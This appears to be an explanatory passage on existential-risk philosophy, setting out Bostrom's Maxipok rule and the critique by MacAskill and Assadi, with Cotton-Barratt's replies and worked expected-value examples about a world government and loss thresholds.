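| Permanent world tyranny | Perhaps | The colony would have to be independent and able to defend itself |
| Hostile superintelligence | Probably not | It could follow people to Mars |
| Shutdown of a simulation | Probably not | Both planets are probably part of the same program |
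| Collapse of the vacuum | No | The destruction spreads at the speed of light |
| Competition that erodes values | No | Independent colonies could make coordination harder |

A colony that needed spare parts or medicines from Earth would outlast it only for a while. Sealed shelters on Earth could protect people from several of the same hazards, probably much sooner and at lower cost. Even after the impact that killed the dinosaurs, Earth had breathable air and oceans of liquid water, which Mars lacks.

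## Maxipok: maximizing the chance of an okay outcome

Bostrom ends his 2002 recommendations with a moral rule he calls Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An outcome is okay if it avoids existential disaster. Bostrom meant the rule for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. He called it "at best" a rule of thumb, since people clearly have moral objectives besides preventing such a disaster.

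Bostrom argued for maxipok on the grounds that an existential disaster would be so bad, and the combined probability of one so substantial, that reducing the risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. He hoped the rule would help people set priorities. Many good causes attract support because helping them feels good, but work on existential risk offers little of that feeling because the goal is abstract and the risks do not yet make anyone suffer. Bostrom therefore suggested giving more social credit to people who work on global safety.

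A year later he put it more strongly, writing that minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's well-being and are neutral about risk.

### Why not plan for the worst case

Bostrom contrasts Maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin has absurd implications here because nobody can eliminate existential risk completely. For example, a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach the Earth at any moment. The worst possible outcome of every action is therefore extinction. Under maximin, the best action is then whichever brings the greatest benefits if extinction is imminent, which implies that everyone should start partying.

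Suppose a group can spend the year either partying or doing work that would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. In the worst case everyone dies either way, but the group would have had more fun partying, so maximin implies that they should party. Maxipok implies that they should do the work, because it raises the chance of an okay outcome from 80% to 90%.

In welfare economics, "maximin" also refers to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of choosing the arrangement that is best for the worst-off class. Bostrom notes that his own objection does not necessarily affect that principle.

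### Two groups of outcomes

Bostrom calls Maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that accepts whatever is good enough instead of looking for the best. A magnificent future and a mediocre one both count as okay under Maxipok, but the rule still requires making the probability of an okay outcome as high as possible.

This makes the rule much easier to use than a full expected-value calculation. It also makes the rule easier to agree on, because rival countries with very different ideas of a good future may still want to avoid extinction. But the rule is a good guide only if the differences among okay futures matter little compared with the difference between an okay future and a disaster.

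In a 2013 reply to a critic, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful if "likely scenarios fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if many plausible futures lie in between. He also allowed that humanity's values and ability to coordinate might vary by degrees, with corresponding effects on the long-term outcome.

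### Existential impact and trajectory impact

The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued against Maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026. They accept that the long-term future matters enormously but deny that reducing existential risk is the only important way to improve it.

They compare each action with a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money available. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. For an action x and the baseline b, with the value of a catastrophe set at zero:

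change in expected value = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making a catastrophe more or less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe occurs. Maxipok takes only the first into account.

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the problem with a world in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. Governments could form a strong world government, which would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. If a future without either problem is worth 1:

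existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The expected value is 0.95 with the world government and 0.99 without it. Maxipok nevertheless favours the world government, because a future that is 5% worse is still okay.

The example has practical relevance because it resembles the global governance that Bostrom considered in 2019 as a protection against dangerous inventions. However, the answer depends on comparing one century's risk with a permanent loss. If the same 1% danger returned in each of ten centuries, humanity would have only a 90% chance of surviving them all without the world government (0.99¹⁰). A government that removed the danger every time would then be the better choice even by expected value, at 0.95 against 0.90.

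### Three arguments for two peaks

MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption that would justify Maxipok "Dichotomy". Under this assumption, the value of the future would very likely be either near zero or near some high value, and no action could move it outside these two ranges. People could therefore do a lot of good only by making the high range more likely, which is the aim of Maxipok.

One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. For example, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. Bostrom suggested something like this in 2013.

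The argument has an economic version. People benefit less from each extra amount they spend on themselves, but may value each additional good deed about as much as the last. If future people are rich enough, even those who care only slightly about doing good might spend nearly everything on it.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no natural limit. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems for their own sake. One person's desire to be the richest person alive is limited, but if many people share it, they can compete without end. People who want to do good may also be mistaken about what is good, and fill space with temples to their god. An immortal dictator might discover the moral truth and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that could change their mind.

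Another argument is that value has an upper limit that is fairly easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, on a restored Earth or beyond it. Hardly anyone would give up this future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If such a utopia is near the limit, most futures that go well might be about equally good.

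However, the limit would have to fall in a narrow range. If it were too high, most good futures would not come near it. If it were so low that the world was already close to it, saving the future would add little.

A bigger difficulty is that badness does not seem to have a similar limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so if value stopped rising at roughly the level of the common-sense utopia, the worst possible future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one was good. Even a tiny probability of that worst future could then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and the best action might be to promote extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok is meant to do.

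The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be vastly better than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical product of this best use "valorium". Making valorium would give a civilization a future so good that a future spent making anything else would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

The evidence comes mostly from human experience, and it is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But the perceived strength of light or sound rises much more slowly than its physical strength, and pleasure may work in a similar way. Most people would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the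 best possible experience, which suggests they do not think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than those moments.

MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about valorium, but they reject the argument for it that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Working cars are also a tiny fraction of possible arrangements, yet General Motors produces them because it deliberately sets out to.

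### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might produce it. The value of the future could then be anywhere between the two peaks, depending on how much space each group controlled.

Suppose the groups that use resources best will control 30% of them, everyone else will produce almost nothing of value, and there is a 1% risk of extinction before then. Removing that risk would add 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 to the expected value of the future. Raising those groups' share from 30% to 31% would add 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, more than three times as much, without preventing any existential catastrophe.

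This argument works best if there are only a few groups. With millions of independent groups, good and bad choices might average out, and most futures without a catastrophe would then have a similar total value. That would bring back something close to Dichotomy, unless the groups had inherited common values that people today could influence.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that all futures are close to 0 or 100, and a 50% chance that they are spread evenly between those values. There is then a 40% chance that the future's value will be between 10 and 90, which is far too high for Dichotomy to hold.

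This would matter less if much more were at stake when Dichotomy is true, because those cases would dominate the calculation. But anyone who gives a theory extra weight because its stakes are a thousand times higher must also consider another theory whose stakes are a million times higher, and so on without end. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that such comparisons give too much weight to extreme theories.

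### Whether smaller changes last

A defender of Maxipok could give up Dichotomy and argue instead that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. On this view, the results of wars, dictatorships and moral reforms eventually fade.

MacAskill and Assadi answer that this would support a different rule, maximizing the chance that civilization of human origin survives. A dictatorship whose effects faded would not be an existential catastrophe. The new rule would also give no priority to preventing AI from exterminating people, because a civilization of machines would still be of human origin.

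They also reject the premise, because they think some values, institutions or divisions of power are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. A dictator who was secure for only ten years could use that time to gain another twenty, and then use advanced AI to stay in power indefinitely.

They would therefore replace the sole focus on existential risk with a list of "grand challenges". A challenge qualifies if decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Governments could postpone some permanent decisions, or write treaties that expire unless countries renew them.

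### Replies to the critique

Cotton-Barratt objects in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that calling Maxipok false is a category mistake, because a rule of thumb cannot be true or false and nobody expects it to be right every time. He says it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might use.

To test the rule, MacAskill and Assadi replace it with a precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible benefit might also have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible reduction in risk. One good exception is enough to refute such a claim. Cotton-Barratt doubts that Bostrom would have accepted the claim, and points out that an exception does not tell anyone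 how to find better actions. To give up Maxipok, people would need a practical alternative and some reason to expect better results from it.

This is a fair criticism of the conclusion that people should move to grand challenges. The 0.1% test requires estimating how much each decision would change the whole future, which is harder than estimating extinction risk. But Bostrom did call existential risk a dominant consideration, so MacAskill and Assadi are attacking a real position.

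Cotton-Barratt also defends a weaker form of Dichotomy, under which most permanent changes that have predictable effects and move the world away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. These changes would therefore be existential catastrophes, which Maxipok already counts. The weaker form allows for exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that does not.

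If this is right, the 5% loss in the world government example is unrealistic. A government that could never be replaced might also prevent people from correcting its other mistakes, so the eventual loss could be far greater. With a loss of 95%, the government would itself be an existential catastrophe and Maxipok would reject it. But Cotton-Barratt presents the claim as an intuition and gives no evidence about how large such losses usually are. MacAskill and Assadi also just assume the 5% for their example, so neither side has shown whether small permanent losses are common.

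A reader commenting on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the critique, raises the more practical objection that people may not know how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI development might make the world safer, or it might let a less careful developer get ahead. This objection counts against grand challenges at least as much as against Maxipok, since it is no easier to predict how a law or treaty will affect values thousands of years from now.

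### How much loss is drastic

The dispute makes the word "drastically" important in Bostrom's definition, because that word separates okay outcomes from disasters. Bostrom gives no figure, but he seems to have a very large loss in mind, since in a whimper what people value survives at most to a "minuscule degree" of what was possible. Forethought similarly counts a loss as drastic if it makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would.

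The choice of threshold can change the answer if futures vary continuously in value. It would hardly matter if futures fell into two clusters, near 0 and near 100, because a loss of 50% and a loss of 90% would separate the same two groups. The table uses the world government example to compare the two thresholds Greaves considered, varying how much value the government would permanently destroy. Without the government, the expected value is 0.99.

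| Permanent loss | Expected value with the government | Better by expected value? | Maxipok, if 50% is drastic | Maxipok, if 90% is drastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.995 | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| 5% | 0.95 | No | Accept | Accept |
| 60% | 0.40 | No | Reject | Accept |
| 95% | 0.05 | No | Reject | Reject |

With the higher threshold, Maxipok would accept the certain loss of 60% of the future's value to avoid a 1% risk of extinction.

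Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Suppose a loss of 4% of the future's value counted as drastic, and people had to choose between losing 5% for certain and a coin toss that would either leave the future intact or kill everyone. Maxipok would favour the coin toss, because it has a 50% chance of an okay outcome and the certain loss has none. Yet the coin toss would preserve only 50% of the future's value in expectation, compared with 95% for the certain loss.
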